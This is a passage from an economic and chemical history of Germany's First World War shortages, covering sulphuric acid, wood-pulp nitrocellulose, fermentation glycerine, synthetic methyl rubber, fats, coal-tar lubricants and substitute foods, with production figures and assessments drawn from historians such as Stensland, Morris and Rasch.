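The sulphur dioxide then reacted with more oxygen and water to form sulphuric acid. Stensland (2009), in *Deutschlands Schwefelbedarf und die Notwendigkeit zum Friedensschluss mit Sowjetrussland im Ersten Weltkrieg*, estimates that Germany imported 80 to 90% of its pyrites before the war. Spain and Portugal were the main suppliers, and their deliveries stopped when the war began. In December 1914 Rathenau wrote that Germany would probably have to rely mostly on its own mines for sulphuric acid.

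The largest German pyrites deposit was at Meggen in Westphalia. Acid makers had preferred foreign ore, which contained more sulphur, and the Spanish ore had also supplied copper. The War Ministry seized Meggen's output in February 1915. Production rose from about 20,000 tonnes a month in 1914 to more than 70,000 in 1918, while the workforce grew from 1,010 in June 1915 to 2,857 in August 1918. About half the workers were prisoners of war at first, and about a quarter in May 1918.

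Zinc smelters also supplied sulphur. They had to roast zinc blende, a sulphide ore, to extract the metal, and the roasting gave off sulphur dioxide. By February 1918 domestic sources supplied 91% of Germany's sulphur. Meggen accounted for 60% of that and zinc blende for 20%.

German mines could meet the army's need for sulphur in 1915. In May the armed forces needed 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes of sulphuric acid for munitions, and Meggen produced enough pyrites that month to make about 35,000. Foreign observers thought Germany was much more vulnerable. That month the Norwegian foreign minister told parliament that Norway was the only country left that could supply Germany with sulphur for munitions. An Italian diplomat claimed that a Norwegian export ban would end the war within three months.

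Norway sold Germany 210,000 tonnes of pyrites in 1915. It cut sales under British pressure to 85,000 tonnes in 1916 and 4,000 in 1917, but Germany kept fighting. Stensland explains that the Germans had stopped relying on Norway by 1915. They reserved Meggen's output for munitions and left Norwegian and Swedish pyrites to civilian industry.

But Stensland goes too far in treating the Norwegian ore as just a bonus for civilians. Every tonne that went to a fertiliser works saved a tonne from another source. German stocks of pyrites fell from 404,000 tonnes in July 1915 to 65,000 in December 1917. Norway delivered 295,000 tonnes over 1915 and 1916. Without that ore, stocks would have run out before the end of 1916 at the same rate of use, and the government would have had to cut off civilian industry or make less ammunition.

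### Acid from gypsum

Germany also had plenty of sulphur in gypsum and anhydrite, two forms of calcium sulphate. Pyrites gives off heat as it burns, but calcium sulphate releases its sulphur only when a kiln heats it strongly. *The Anhydrite Process for Sulfuric Acid and Cement* describes how W. J. Müller and H. H. Kühne of Bayer lowered the necessary temperature by adding coke and clay. At 500 to 700°C the coke turned about a quarter of the calcium sulphate into calcium sulphide:

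CaSO₄ + 2C → CaS + 2CO₂

In a hotter part of the kiln, the sulphide reacted with the rest of the sulphate:

3CaSO₄ + CaS → 4CaO + 4SO₂

The clay combined with the lime (CaO), which drove the reaction forward and left a cement clinker. The process needed exactly three parts of sulphate to one of sulphide. Too little coke left excess sulphate that melted in the kiln and damaged its lining, while too much left sulphide that spoiled the clinker.

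Bayer began work on a pilot plant at Leverkusen in 1913 and made its first acid there in 1916. The plant's two kilns could make 50,000 tonnes of clinker a year and about 4,300 tonnes of acid a month. The army needed about 51,000 tonnes of acid in August 1916. Leverkusen was essentially an experiment and probably made much less than its capacity. Bayer threw all the clinker away during the war, since only the acid mattered. The process was still difficult in 1931, when the British company ICI lit a similar kiln at Billingham. That kiln ran for fewer than 40 days that year and produced no usable clinker.

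BASF used gypsum more simply, to make fertiliser without sulphuric acid. In its Merseburg process, ammonium carbonate reacted with the calcium sulphate in gypsum to form ammonium sulphate, which other works made from ammonia and sulphuric acid. This saved 3.5 tonnes of acid for every tonne of nitrogen. Making fertiliser containing 15,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year this way would have saved as much acid as Leverkusen could produce at full capacity.

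### Wood instead of cotton

Germany had to import cotton, which is almost pure cellulose. German forests could supply cellulose too, but wood also contains resins, gums, fats and lignin, the substance that makes it stiff. Vaupel notes that these impurities caused new problems for manufacturers. Nitric acid reacts with them as well as with the cellulose, and some of the products are unstable. If these products remain in the powder, they slowly break down in storage and can make it decompose or catch fire.

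The powder makers therefore had to change their methods more than the powder itself. They needed well-purified pulp, and they had to boil and wash the nitrocellulose thoroughly to remove what the purification had missed. They also had to dry and shred the pulp first so that the acid would reach the fibres evenly. After that, according to *Manufacture of smokeless powder*, the procedure is the same as for cotton.

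German factories made all their wartime nitrocellulose from wood pulp and kept using the pulp until 1924, after the great inflation. They would hardly have used wood pulp for so long in peacetime if it had made poor nitrocellulose. They probably went back to cotton when they could afford to import it again.

A tonne of nitrocellulose contains about 0.6 tonnes of cellulose. The Hindenburg Programme called for 12,000 tonnes of powder a month, which would have taken roughly 7,000 tonnes of purified pulp. Makers of paper yarn and artificial silk also wanted pulp. Most pulp mills used sulphite, a sulphur compound, to dissolve the lignin, so replacing cotton with pulp used up some of the sulphur that the acid works needed.

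### Glycerine from sugar

Before the war glycerine was a by-product of splitting fats to make soap and candles. The fat shortage therefore reduced the supply of nitroglycerine as well as food. Chemists at BASF and elsewhere tried to synthesise glycerine and failed, but yeast could make it from sugar.

Louis Pasteur noticed in the nineteenth century that yeast makes a little glycerine whenever it ferments sugar into alcohol. The biochemist Carl Neuberg began studying this in 1911 and found that certain chemicals increased the amount. Wilhelm Connstein and Karl Lüdecke developed the idea into an industrial process, which their company patented in 1915. It became known as Protol.

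Yeast splits a sugar molecule into two pieces with three carbon atoms each. Normally it turns both into carbon dioxide and acetaldehyde, then adds hydrogen to the acetaldehyde to make alcohol. Connstein and Lüdecke added sodium sulphite, which binds to the acetaldehyde so that the yeast cannot add hydrogen to it. The hydrogen goes to the other three-carbon piece instead and turns it into glycerine:

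C₆H₁₂O₆ → C₃H₈O₃ + CH₃CHO + CO₂

Only half of each sugar molecule can become glycerine, so 100 kilograms of sugar can yield at most 51 kilograms of glycerine. The real yield was lower because the yeast still made some alcohol. The factories eventually made more than 1,000 tonnes of glycerine a month. Vaupel calls the process uneconomic, but writes that all glycerine production in Germany and Austria-Hungary depended on it from 1916 to 1918. But soapmakers must still have recovered a little glycerine from the fat they had.

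Making 1,000 tonnes of glycerine a month would have taken 4,000 to 5,000 tonnes of sugar, at a yield of 20 to 25%. Spread over about 65 million Germans, that was 8 to 10 calories a day each, a small loss even in the turnip winter. Making the same amount from fat would have meant splitting about 10,000 tonnes a month, since fat yields roughly a tenth of its weight in glycerine. That was about 35 grams a week for each person, when the weekly ration was only 70 to 100 grams. The sugar process was uneconomic at peacetime prices, but it saved fat, which was much scarcer than sugar.

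Making glycerine by fermentation also required sulphur for the sulphite. One molecule of sulphite binds one of acetaldehyde, so 1,000 tonnes of glycerine required sulphite containing at least 350 tonnes of sulphur, although the factories may have recovered some of it. The acid works used far more sulphur than this.

The other approach was to replace glycerine with ethylene glycol, a similar alcohol that can also be turned into an explosive. Friedrich Bergius, a chemist at the firm Th. Goldschmidt in Essen, had a synthesis that worked in the laboratory. Shortages of materials and labour delayed the factory, which started up only in 1918 and kept having to stop, so glycol came too late to help the army much.

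### What limited powder output in 1917 and 1918

The Hindenburg Programme called for powder production to rise from 6,000 to 12,000 tonnes a month within six months. The factories did not reach that rate until April 1918, more than a year late. By then, glycerine was probably no longer an obstacle, because it could be made by fermentation. A thousand tonnes of glycerine could make up to 2,500 tonnes of nitroglycerine, equal to about a fifth of the planned monthly weight of powder, and only double-base powder contained nitroglycerine.

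Sulphuric acid is a likelier cause of the delay. Stensland finds that the works met 77% of the need for munitions acid in February 1917 but only 54% in November. They made about 58,000 tonnes in both months, and the share fell because the army's stated need grew from 75,000 to 109,000 tonnes.

The mine at Meggen could not keep up with these plans. Its target for May 1917 was 80,000 tonnes of pyrites, but it produced less than 52,000 because it lacked workers and heavy equipment. By December the acid works had only about ten days' supply of pyrites, including shipments in transit, down from three or four months' supply at the start of the war.

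The army could still have taken more sulphur from civilians. Civilian industry used about 30,000 tonnes in July and August 1917 together, enough to make roughly 46,000 tonnes of acid a month. That would have covered most of the shortfall in November, if the acid works could have processed the sulphur. Between 50 and 60% of this sulphur went into fertiliser. Makers of superphosphate, a phosphate fertiliser, often left part of their sulphur allocation unused because they could not get enough phosphate from abroad.

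Events in 1918 also suggest that the stated need for acid was too high, at least for powder. When the factories made 12,000 tonnes of powder a month in April, the army was asking for only about 55,000 tonnes of acid, slightly less than the works had made in November. The army may have cut high-explosive production to free acid for powder. If it did not, the works had enough acid for the powder programme months before the factories completed it, so the delay must have had other causes, such as the shortages of coal and labour.

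Stensland argues that the lack of sulphur helped drive Germany to make peace with Soviet Russia. The timing fits, since stocks were at their lowest in December 1917, when the two sides agreed an armistice, and recovered once the fighting in the east had stopped. That month Ludendorff also listed sulphur imports among Germany's economic aims in Italy, to spare Germany's own small stocks. But the high command also needed the eastern troops for its offensive in France, so sulphur was probably an extra reason for peace at most.

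In 1918 the next shortage may have been steel. According to Stensland, the army reportedly no longer needed full powder production because a lack of steel had left it with too few shells. By the end of the war the acid works had rebuilt their stocks to about six weeks' supply.

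## Rubber: recycling, synthetic rubber and doing without

German chemists found new ways to make nitric acid, acetone and glycerine, but they could not make natural rubber, which comes from the sap of tropical trees. Their best substitute was a different and much worse material. It was still worth having because the army needed rubber for tyres, waterproof cloth, balloons, cable insulation, boots, battery cases and gas masks.

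### How little rubber arrived

Germany imported 16,525 tonnes of rubber in 1913, more than any country except the United States and Britain. The historian of chemistry Peter Morris gives the wartime supply, in tonnes, in his chapter in Vaupel:

| Period | Imported | Seized |
|---|---:|---:|
| August–December 1914 | 2,583 | 219 |
| 1915 | 260 | 657 |
| 1916 | 668 | 37 |
| 1917 | 25 in total | – |
| 1918 | 2 | 222 |

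Germany obtained about 4,700 tonnes during the war, which would have lasted less than three and a half months at the 1913 rate. More than half of it came in the first five months, when neutral middlemen were still buying rubber in London and sending it through the Netherlands. Britain stopped this trade in October 1914. According to 1914-1918-online's *Rubber* (2015), these purchases met industry's needs for a year. That can be right only if factories had large stocks or had already cut their use drastically, since the rubber that arrived by December equalled two months of pre-war imports.

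In 1916 the *Deutschland*, an unarmed merchant submarine, twice carried rubber from the United States through the blockade, landing 300 tonnes in September and 200 in December. This was three-quarters of the rubber Germany imported that year, though only 11 days' worth of pre-war imports. Scientific American's *A Political Submarine, 1916* calls the cargo tiny compared with the propaganda victory. Stocks of natural rubber had fallen to about 200 tonnes in August, so the first voyage alone more than doubled them. The route closed when the United States entered the war in April 1917. After that, the largest haul was 174 tonnes that the German raider *Wolf* had taken from Allied ships.

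### Doing without

Factories had three materials to put in place of natural rubber, or to stretch it with: reclaimed rubber, which they recovered from worn-out goods; factice, a rubbery substance made from vegetable oil; and methyl rubber, which was synthetic. There are no output figures for factice, but Morris gives enough for a rough comparison of the others, in tonnes a month:

| Material | Before the war | August 1916 to December 1918 |
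|---|---:|---:|
| Natural rubber | 1,377 | about 30 |
| Reclaimed rubber | 547 | 430 |
| Methyl rubber | 0 | 55 |
| Total | 1,924 | about 515 |

The pre-war column shows imports and output. The wartime figure for natural rubber comes from arrivals and the fall in stocks, and the one for methyl rubber is average output. The total fell by almost three-quarters. German users lost somewhat less, because some pre-war rubber had gone into exported goods, but they still met most of the shortage by doing without.

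Germany saved the most rubber on wheels. Air-filled tyres were still fairly new, and most vehicles went back to metal or wooden rims. Some cars ran on iron tyres with steel springs. The army prescribed standard tyre sizes, and a wartime motoring article on Zwischengas argued that five or six sizes would do instead of 30.

Iron tyres made lorries less useful on muddy ground and wore out their engines and bodies faster. In Austria-Hungary, lorries without rubber tyres damaged roads and even buildings, according to *Rubber goods*, an article on daily life in the Habsburg Empire. In 1917 the authorities there limited these lorries to 9 kilometres an hour on paved roads and 12 on unpaved ones. At those speeds a lorry could still carry a heavy load but was hardly faster than a horse and cart.

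Other users switched materials. The German gas mask of 1915 was mainly rubber-coated cloth, which manufacturers had first developed for Zeppelin skins, but the 1917 and 1918 models were mainly leather. Ernolith, a plastic made from formaldehyde, yeast and brewery waste, replaced some ebonite, the hard rubber used for electrical parts. It was invented in 1912 and stayed on sale after the war.

### Reclaimed rubber and factice

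Manufacturers harden raw rubber by heating it with sulphur, which ties its long molecules together. This process, vulcanisation, keeps rubber from going sticky in summer and brittle in winter, but it also means that nobody can melt down an old tyre and mould a new one. In 1899 the American chemist Arthur Marks patented a way to reclaim the rubber. He heated scrap under pressure in a solution of sodium hydroxide, which Germany could make from its own salt. This treatment destroyed the fabric in the tyre and left the rubber soft enough to work again.

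A small rubber-reclaiming industry around Hanover produced 6,568 tonnes in the year before the war. Germany also sent scrap to Britain and the United States for processing until the war ended this trade. The works could also draw on requisitioned tyres, and on scrap from occupied and neutral countries, which came to 662 tonnes in 1917.

From August 1916 to December 1918 the works produced an average of 305 tonnes of reclaimed rubber a month, while factories used 430. Morris puts the decline from the pre-war level at about 20%, which fits the amount used, but production had fallen by 44%. Factories made up the shortfall from stocks of rubber reclaimed earlier, which shrank from 6,354 tonnes to 2,689. At that rate the stocks would have run out in the autumn of 1920.

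Some reclaimed rubber was left over despite the shortage because it was weaker than new rubber, and factories had to blend the two for tyres and many other goods. At the end of 1918 they had only 162 tonnes of natural rubber, so more reclaimed rubber would have done little good without more new rubber.

Factice helped to stretch the rubber mixture. Its makers usually heated rapeseed oil with sulphur to about 200°C, which gave a brown, rubbery solid. They made a white version at a lower temperature, using a compound of sulphur and chlorine. Rubber firms had added factice before the war because it was cheap, typically at about 10% of the mixture, and they probably added more during the war. But rapeseed oil was also food, so making factice worsened Germany's extreme shortage of fats.

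### How Bayer made methyl rubber

Natural rubber consists of long chains of a small molecule called isoprene. Bayer took up the search for a synthetic version in 1906, after the price of natural rubber had more than doubled in six years. Its chemist Fritz Hofmann made a rubber from isoprene in 1909, but isoprene was expensive. The company turned to a similar molecule, dimethylbutadiene, which has one extra carbon atom with its hydrogen and which Bayer could make from acetone. Two molecules of acetone join and take up hydrogen to form pinacol:

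2C₃H₆O + 2H → C₆H₁₄O₂

Pinacol then gives up two molecules of water and becomes dimethylbutadiene:

C₆H₁₄O₂ → C₆H₁₀ + 2H₂O

Over time, the molecules of this liquid link into chains, a reaction called polymerisation, and the liquid becomes methyl rubber. Each tonne of rubber takes at least 1.4 tonnes of acetone.

Bayer had a pilot plant running in 1911, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008), and the tyre company Continental made tyres from a blend of methyl and natural rubber. Kaiser Wilhelm II had a set on his car. But air quickly attacked the new rubber, which became clear in 1912, just as Bayer's head, Carl Duisberg, was announcing the success in New York. Lumps fell off the tyres, and in cold weather they flattened under parked cars, so some owners jacked their cars up. Meanwhile the new plantations in Asia had begun to produce, and the London price of natural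 rubber fell from a peak of 12 shillings and 9 pence in 1910 to 2 shillings in 1913. Continental gave up its synthetic tyres in 1912, and Bayer withdrew a year later.

Few people wanted to go back to methyl rubber in 1914. It had a bad reputation, and making it used acetone and aluminium, which the arms industry needed. Bayer tried making acetone from potatoes, but stopped once other firms were making it cheaply from acetylene. Two companies then found that methyl rubber made good enough ebonite for battery cases, and in 1917 Bayer opened a new plant at Leverkusen.

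It made two kinds, a hard type called H and a soft type called W. To make H, workers added a little finished rubber to the liquid as a seed and left it in barrels for several months, until it turned into a white mass like cauliflower. W formed somewhat faster at 70°C, but workers had to dig it out of the vessel, and it had only a tenth of the strength of natural rubber. BASF made a third type, using sodium to start the polymerisation. It was about as weak as W but easier to work, and went mainly into cable insulation.

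### What methyl rubber was worth

Morris finds that wartime output of synthetic rubber was about 1,750 tonnes. Many writers give 2,500, a figure Morris suspects goes back to an article Hofmann wrote in 1928, after he had left Bayer and probably lost access to its records. Bayer made 120 kilograms in 1915, but by the summer of 1918 it was making more than 110 tonnes a month, about 8% of the pre-war import rate, at three times the cost of natural rubber.

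Even 8% is too favourable a figure, because about four-fifths of it was the hard type. That left some 22 tonnes a month of the soft type for tyres and balloon fabric. The rubber company Peters Union made tyres from a mixture of methyl and reclaimed rubber, but they lasted only 2,000 kilometres on the Russian front.

A lorry that drove 50 kilometres a day would have worn out a set of these tyres in 40 days. If a set contained 100 kilograms of the mixture, which is low for a heavy lorry, and half of this was methyl rubber, 22 tonnes would have made 440 sets a month. That would have kept fewer than 600 lorries running, even if none of the rubber had gone into balloons.

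The hard type was probably more valuable. A battery case has to resist acid and keep its shape, but it does not have to stretch or withstand bad roads as a tyre does, so the faults of methyl rubber mattered less. Submarines ran on batteries under water, and Germany was relying heavily on its submarines in 1917. The soft type was also more useful than its small tonnage suggests, because tyre makers could blend it with reclaimed rubber.

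In the late summer of 1918 the War Raw Materials Department proposed two more plants, at Worringen on the Rhine and at Spergau, near Leuna. These plants would have raised output to 450 tonnes a month, almost a third of the pre-war import rate. The planners must have thought that poor rubber at three times the price was better than none. They dropped the scheme two months later, when the war ended.

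### An army with few lorries

Germany could survive on so little rubber mainly because its army hardly used motor vehicles. The country had fewer than 10,000 registered lorries in 1914, and the army mobilised about 4,000 motor vehicles of all kinds. The high command planned to move troops by rail. Horses pulled most supplies from the railhead, which was usually enough on a front that barely moved for years.

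A British airman shot down near the Somme at the end of 1916 described German transport in Commercial Motor's *The Hun Mechanical Transport* (1919). In five hours on the main roads behind the heaviest fighting, he saw miles of horse-drawn carts but only a few lorries and an old Berlin bus carrying the lightly wounded. The lorry he rode in and the bus both still had rubber tyres. This is one man's hostile account of one stretch of front, but it suggests that in 1916 the army was saving its rubber for a few vehicles.

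The lack of lorries did more harm in 1918, when the armies began to move again. By that summer the Allies were moving troops by lorry almost as much as by rail, according to Brewminate's *Supply and Logistics in World War I*, while the Germans had far fewer lorries and had lost tens of thousands of horses to overwork, disease and hunger. CounterPunch's *1918* (2018) describes the Allied victory as partly one of rubber tyres over steel wheels, and reports that Ludendorff later called it a victory of French trucks over German trains.

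The rubber shortage surely slowed Germany's lorries, but it is a weaker explanation for why there were so few. 1914-1918-online finds that the high command recognised the importance of lorries only in the second half of the war, when it was too late to build up reserves of rubber or oil. French industry alone supplied the Allied armies with 65,600 cars and lorries. Germany would have needed fuel, steel and workers as well as tyres to match that, and it was short of all four.

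A lack of rubber was at most a minor reason that Germany built so few tanks, though Morris cautiously suggests that it may have held them back. Germany completed only 20 of its A7V tanks, while the Allies had more than 6,000 tanks. Tanks ran on steel tracks and needed little rubber. Fasse (2007), in *Im Zeichen des „Tankdrachen“*, a dissertation on tank warfare on the Western Front, cites a March 1917 warning from the War Raw Materials Department that it could find the materials for the tanks already planned, but that any more would mean making less powder and fewer submarines and artillery fuses. The high command also thought the A7V a poor vehicle, with a low nose that caught on rough ground. Kennedy (2016), in *Tanks and Tank Warfare*, likewise blames the tank's poor performance and the scarcity of labour and materials.

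### What later synthetic rubber owed to the war

Bayer kept producing methyl rubber until June 1919, mainly because earlier batches were still slowly solidifying. It then stopped because natural rubber was cheap again and nobody who could buy it wanted the substitute.

German research on synthetic rubber resumed because Britain had restricted rubber exports from Malaya in 1922 to protect its planters, and the price shot up in July 1925. Bayer, BASF and Hoechst were then merging into IG Farben, which turned to a different molecule, butadiene, and looked for faster ways to polymerise it. The company eventually succeeded with Buna S, which combined butadiene with styrene and was very different from the wartime rubber. Four of the leading researchers had joined IG Farben or its predecessors only between 1925 and 1927.

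1914-1918-online credits the wartime work with making industrial production possible in the 1930s. Morris disagrees, and the chemistry supports him, because IG Farben learned from methyl rubber mostly what to avoid. One useful legacy was the wider use of additives that protect rubber from the air. Bayer had added them to methyl rubber to make it last longer, though an American firm had used them as early as 1906.

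Methyl rubber had more influence through its reputation. Many Germans, including Hitler, remembered it as a triumph that had kept the war effort going. IG Farben would have been content to sell a small amount of special rubber at a profit, but Hitler wanted enough to replace imports. In September 1935 he announced a factory before the company had decided which rubber to make. In 1943 IG Farben produced 110,500 tonnes of Buna S, more than 80 times the yearly rate that Bayer had reached with methyl rubber in the summer of 1918.

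## Fats, lubricants and substitute foods

Germany could fight with very little rubber because its army moved mostly by rail and horse, but it had no similar way to cope with a shortage of fat. People needed fat for energy, and factories needed it to make soap and glycerine. Nobody in Germany found a way to make edible fat during the war, so the country mostly went without it. The mineral oils that kept machines running were also scarce.

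### How much fat Germany lost

Germans depended for their fat on imported oilseeds, lard and butter, and on imported fodder, which their own cows and pigs turned into more butter and lard. The Eltzbacher commission estimated that 42% of fats were imported, about twice the share it estimated for calories.

*Weekly Rations (October 1918)*, from German History in Documents and Images, lists 57 grams of fat and 25 grams of butter in a week's rations. Howard puts the fat ration in the second half of 1918 at 7% of pre-war consumption. If the ration was 57 to 70 grams a week, people had eaten roughly 800 to 1,000 grams a week before the war, or 115 to 145 grams a day, which must include the fat in meat, milk and cheese. For 65 million people, that is about 3 million tonnes a year, of which imports would have supplied well over a million.

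Fat contains about nine calories per gram, more than twice as much as starch or protein. At the lower estimate, fat had given each person about 1,000 calories a day, and the weekly ration of 57 grams gave 73 a day. To make up the difference, someone living on rations would have needed an extra 1.3 kilograms of potatoes a day, or almost 3 kilograms of swedes. People also got some fat from milk, meat and the black market.

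Soldiers noticed the shortage too. In the summer of 1916, Dominik Richert, an Alsatian in the German army, was eating lard substitute and a grey lard that the men called Hindenburg fat or monkey fat, according to Mental Floss' *Starvation Stalks Europe*.

Farmers could legally keep more fat than townspeople received. Deutsches Reich's *Die Kriegsernährungs-Wirtschaft 1917* (1917), an official handbook on the food economy, gives their limit as 180 grams a week. The government cut this to 125 grams in mid-December 1916, after the farmers' council had asked them to accept less. It also reserved whole milk mainly for young children, mothers and the sick so that dairies could make more butter, though this did not increase the total amount of fat.

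The British knew that fat was one of Germany's weak points. *Food of the War*, a press report, describes how a committee of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, drew attention to the country's lack of fats and urged a tighter blockade.

### Why chemists could not make fat

A fat molecule consists of glycerine joined to three fatty acids, which are straight chains of usually 16 or 18 carbon atoms. By 1914 the food industry knew how to turn one fat into another. Napoleon III had offered a prize in 1866 for a cheap substitute for butter, and the French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès won it with margarine made from slaughterhouse fat. From about 1905 manufacturers could also make margarine from plant oils by hardening them, which means adding hydrogen over a nickel catalyst. The main fat in olive oil, for example, becomes a solid:

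C₅₇H₁₀₄O₆ + 3H₂ → C₅₇H₁₁₀O₆

Hardening let manufacturers put whale oil and other liquid oils into margarine, but they still had to obtain the oil. The oil molecule takes up six hydrogen atoms during hardening, which add less than 1% to its weight, so a factory needs almost a tonne of oil to make a tonne of hard fat.

Margarine was a good substitute for butter. Vaupel notes that it was just as nourishing, though it tasted different. But its success before the war had made Germany more vulnerable to blockade, since much of the oil came from abroad, while butter could be produced in Germany.

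Germany made ammonia and acetone from coal, but not fats. Coal tar consists mainly of molecules built from rings of carbon atoms, and nobody had a practical way to build the long chains of a fatty acid from them. Franz Fischer, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Coal Research in Mülheim, did make greases from tar to replace the animal fat used on leather. These greases only had to keep the leather supple and did not need to be digestible, as a food fat would.

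In 1925, Fischer and his colleague Hans Tropsch found a way to make long carbon chains from carbon monoxide and hydrogen. Under the Nazis, German chemists made edible fat from coal, but Vaupel says the process was uneconomic and even led to toxic products. So the project failed even with another two decades of research and a government that cared little about cost.

Making glycerine from sugar had solved only a small part of the problem, because the fatty acids hold nearly all of a fat's energy.

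Germany was short of calories as well as fat, so it made sense for farmers to plant potatoes rather than more oilseeds. A hectare of rapeseed yields perhaps 400 kilograms of oil, or 3.6 million calories, while a hectare of potatoes at the 1914 yield gave nearly three times as much energy. Rapeseed also needs a lot of nitrogen, which farmers did not have. They could have grown more oilseeds, since Germany had given up most of its oilseed land only because imports were cheaper, but replacing 1.1 million tonnes of imported fat would have taken about 2.75 million hectares, roughly four-fifths of the area under potatoes.

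### Bones, fruit stones and dishwater

The government tried to recover fat that people had been throwing away. From April 1916 it banned people from burning or burying bones, or using them unprocessed as fertiliser. Households had to keep bones separate from other rubbish and were encouraged to sell them to dealers. According to the Deutsches Reich handbook, people were not allowed to extract the fat at home because factories could extract far more. Restaurants, butchers and canneries had to skim the grease from their dishwater and deliver it to a war committee for oils and fats. Rendering works boiled down dead animals for fat and fodder, and schoolchildren collected fruit stones for the oil in their kernels.

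These campaigns could never have replaced the imports. If Germans still ate about 1.3 million tonnes of meat a year in 1918, as Howard's figures for soldiers, farmers and townspeople suggest, the bones might have weighed 260,000 tonnes. At 10% fat, factories that received every bone could have recovered 26,000 tonnes of fat, about 2% of the lost imports. Some of that fat would not have been a gain, because cooks had already been boiling bones for soup.

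Fruit stones could supply even less fat. A stone is mostly shell, and only about 5% of its weight is oil. To give everyone one extra gram of fat a week, Germany would have needed some 68,000 tonnes of stones a year, from about 1.4 million tonnes of plums and cherries. The whole German fruit harvest, including apples and pears, was about 2.5 million tonnes a year before the war.

But the comparison with pre-war imports is a little unfair. Shared equally, 26,000 tonnes of bone fat would have given each person almost 8 grams a week, which was very little compared with the 800 grams of peacetime but a seventh of the fat ration of October 1918. Collecting bones also took no land and little fertiliser or coal. Even if the factories recovered only half of the fat they could have, the effort was probably worthwhile.

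Fodder yeast was a more ambitious scheme. Yeast grows quickly in an aerated solution of sugar and ammonium salts and turns the nitrogen in the salts into protein. Dried yeast is about half protein, so it could replace some of the protein in imported oilcake, but it contains only a few per cent fat. Replacing even about 12,000 tonnes of nitrogen, a tenth of the amount in Germany's pre-war fodder imports, would have taken some 150,000 tonnes of dried yeast. The ammonia would have had to come from the farms or the army, and the sugar from people's rations.

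Soapmakers had the same difficulty as margarine makers because they also needed fat as a raw material. Boiling fat with an alkali splits off the glycerine and leaves soap. One end of a soap molecule mixes with grease and the other with water, which lets water carry the grease away. During the war, soapmakers bulked out their soap with clay, which helps to scour dirty hands but cannot replace the soap. If a bar was four-fifths clay, it contained only a fifth as much soap as an ordinary bar of the same size.

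### Lubricants from coal

Chemists had more freedom in replacing lubricants than edible fats, because a lubricant does not have to be digestible. It needs the right thickness at the machine's temperature and pressure, and it must not foam, corrode the metal or break down quickly in air. Many different liquids can meet these conditions.

Before the war, Germany imported about 260,000 tonnes of lubricants a year (the sum of figures in Manfred Rasch's chapter in Vaupel). The United States and Russia supplied almost three-quarters. The rest came from Austria-Hungary, whose Galician oilfields Russia held until the spring of 1915, and Romania, which joined the Allies in August 1916. Germany itself produced only 150,000 tonnes of poor-quality crude oil a year.

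The first response was to use less lubricant. In February 1915 the government and the large oil firms founded a war company for lubricating oil. Tests showed factories could have saved about a third of their peacetime lubricants without damaging their machines. If peacetime use was close to the volume of imports, the saving would have been nearly 90,000 tonnes a year. Workers washed the oil out of cleaning rags that they had previously burned in boilers. Railway carriages switched from oil-gas lamps to carbide lamps, which left more paraffin oil for making lubricants.

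The company also stretched mineral oil with graphite, plant oils, tallow and whale oil. Graphite was sensible, but the others were fats that people could have used for food or soap. A factory near Ghent, in occupied Belgium, made a thickener called Voltol by passing an electric discharge of up to 5,000 volts through whale or fish oil. Adding 10% of it made thin oils thick enough for aircraft engines. The owner, who had invented the process, refused to cooperate after the Germans began deporting Belgian workers, so the company took over his factory in November 1916.

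The main new source of oil was low-temperature tar. Coke ovens heat coal to more than 1,000°C, which turns most of the tar into ring-shaped molecules such as benzene and naphthalene. At 400 to 600°C, coal gives more tar, and more of it is suitable for petrol and lubricants. Hard coal yielded 8 to 12% of its weight in tar, and brown coal (lignite) yielded 10 to 20%. Franz Fischer and his colleague Wilhelm Gluud heated the coal in a slowly turning drum so that no part of it became too hot. Nobody built a large plant with these drums during the war, partly because steel and workers were scarce and partly because the process left soft coke that was useless in blast furnaces.

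Steelworks could get similar tar from the generators that made gas for their furnaces. But a generator that also recovered tar needed more labour and 15 to 18% more coal to deliver the same energy in gas. If it reached the yields given for hard coal, each tonne of tar took one to two tonnes of extra coal. That was much less than the seven tonnes of coal that later hydrogenation plants needed per tonne of fuel, though the tar still had to be refined. By 1917, however, the Hindenburg Programme had made coal scarce too.

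The oils were also worse than those from petroleum. They contained wax and asphalt that were hard to remove, and they thickened into resin in hot bearings, where lubrication mattered most. They were heavier than water, so any water in the oil rose to the top and interfered with lubrication. The railways used a great deal of lubricant, and a seized bearing could disable a locomotive. Even so, Rasch thinks the tar generators did a lot to relieve the shortage.

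Two bolder projects failed. Friedrich Bergius wanted to turn coal and heavy oil into light oils with hydrogen at high pressure. His employer, Th. Goldschmidt, had spent more than 3.2 million marks by the end of 1917 and twice that by the end of 1918, but the trial plant was not working when the war ended. The navy wanted submarine fuel made from naphthalene, and in May 1916 a group led by Deutsche Bank promised to build a works near Dessau within six months that would produce 30,000 tonnes a year. The works hydrogenated its first few tonnes in October 1917. Fires and chemical problems held it back, and in August 1918 it made 764 tonnes, less than a third of the planned monthly output.

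Rasch blames these failures on companies going straight from the laboratory to a large plant. BASF had spent years on the Haber-Bosch process before the war and knew how to handle hydrogen under pressure. The government also lost interest in new processes whenever it expected to get petroleum instead. After German troops conquered Romania, officials preferred to repair the oilfields there, which for a while looked like the quicker solution.

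Germany coped with its oil shortage by using less, blending oils, and drawing on tar oils and captured wells. Industry had the minimum of lubricant it needed until the end of the war, although the air force sometimes cancelled missions for lack of petrol. This was a poor result by peacetime standards, but much better than anything chemists achieved with edible fat.

### What a substitute food had to replace

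Vaupel argues that anyone looking for a substitute must first decide which properties of the original are essential. For food, these include calories, fat and protein in a form the body can use. Taste, texture and shelf life also matter, but a product that copies only these fails if people relied on the original for nourishment.

The meat extract of the chemist Justus von Liebig, which went into industrial production in 1863, is an early example. Liebig claimed it had the food value of meat and would help feed the poor. His critics rightly replied that it was a flavouring, because it kept much of the taste of beef but little of its protein or fat.

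People eat some other foods mainly for their taste. During the war, German chemists made artificial pepper from coal by synthesising a compound similar to the one that makes pepper hot and putting it on a tasteless carrier. Since nobody eats pepper for its calories, the substitute worked reasonably well until real pepper returned. Coffee also has hardly any calories, so people who drank acorn coffee instead missed the flavour and caffeine but were no hungrier.

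Flour was a more serious matter. *How Germany seeks to make good her shortage of food-stuffs* (Robinson, 1918) shows some of the wild plants that Germans were using, and the accompanying description mentions bread stretched with potatoes, beans, reedmace and even straw. Potatoes and beans are nourishing, but straw mostly adds bulk because people cannot digest its cellulose, so a loaf that was one-tenth straw had about a tenth less nourishment for the same weight.

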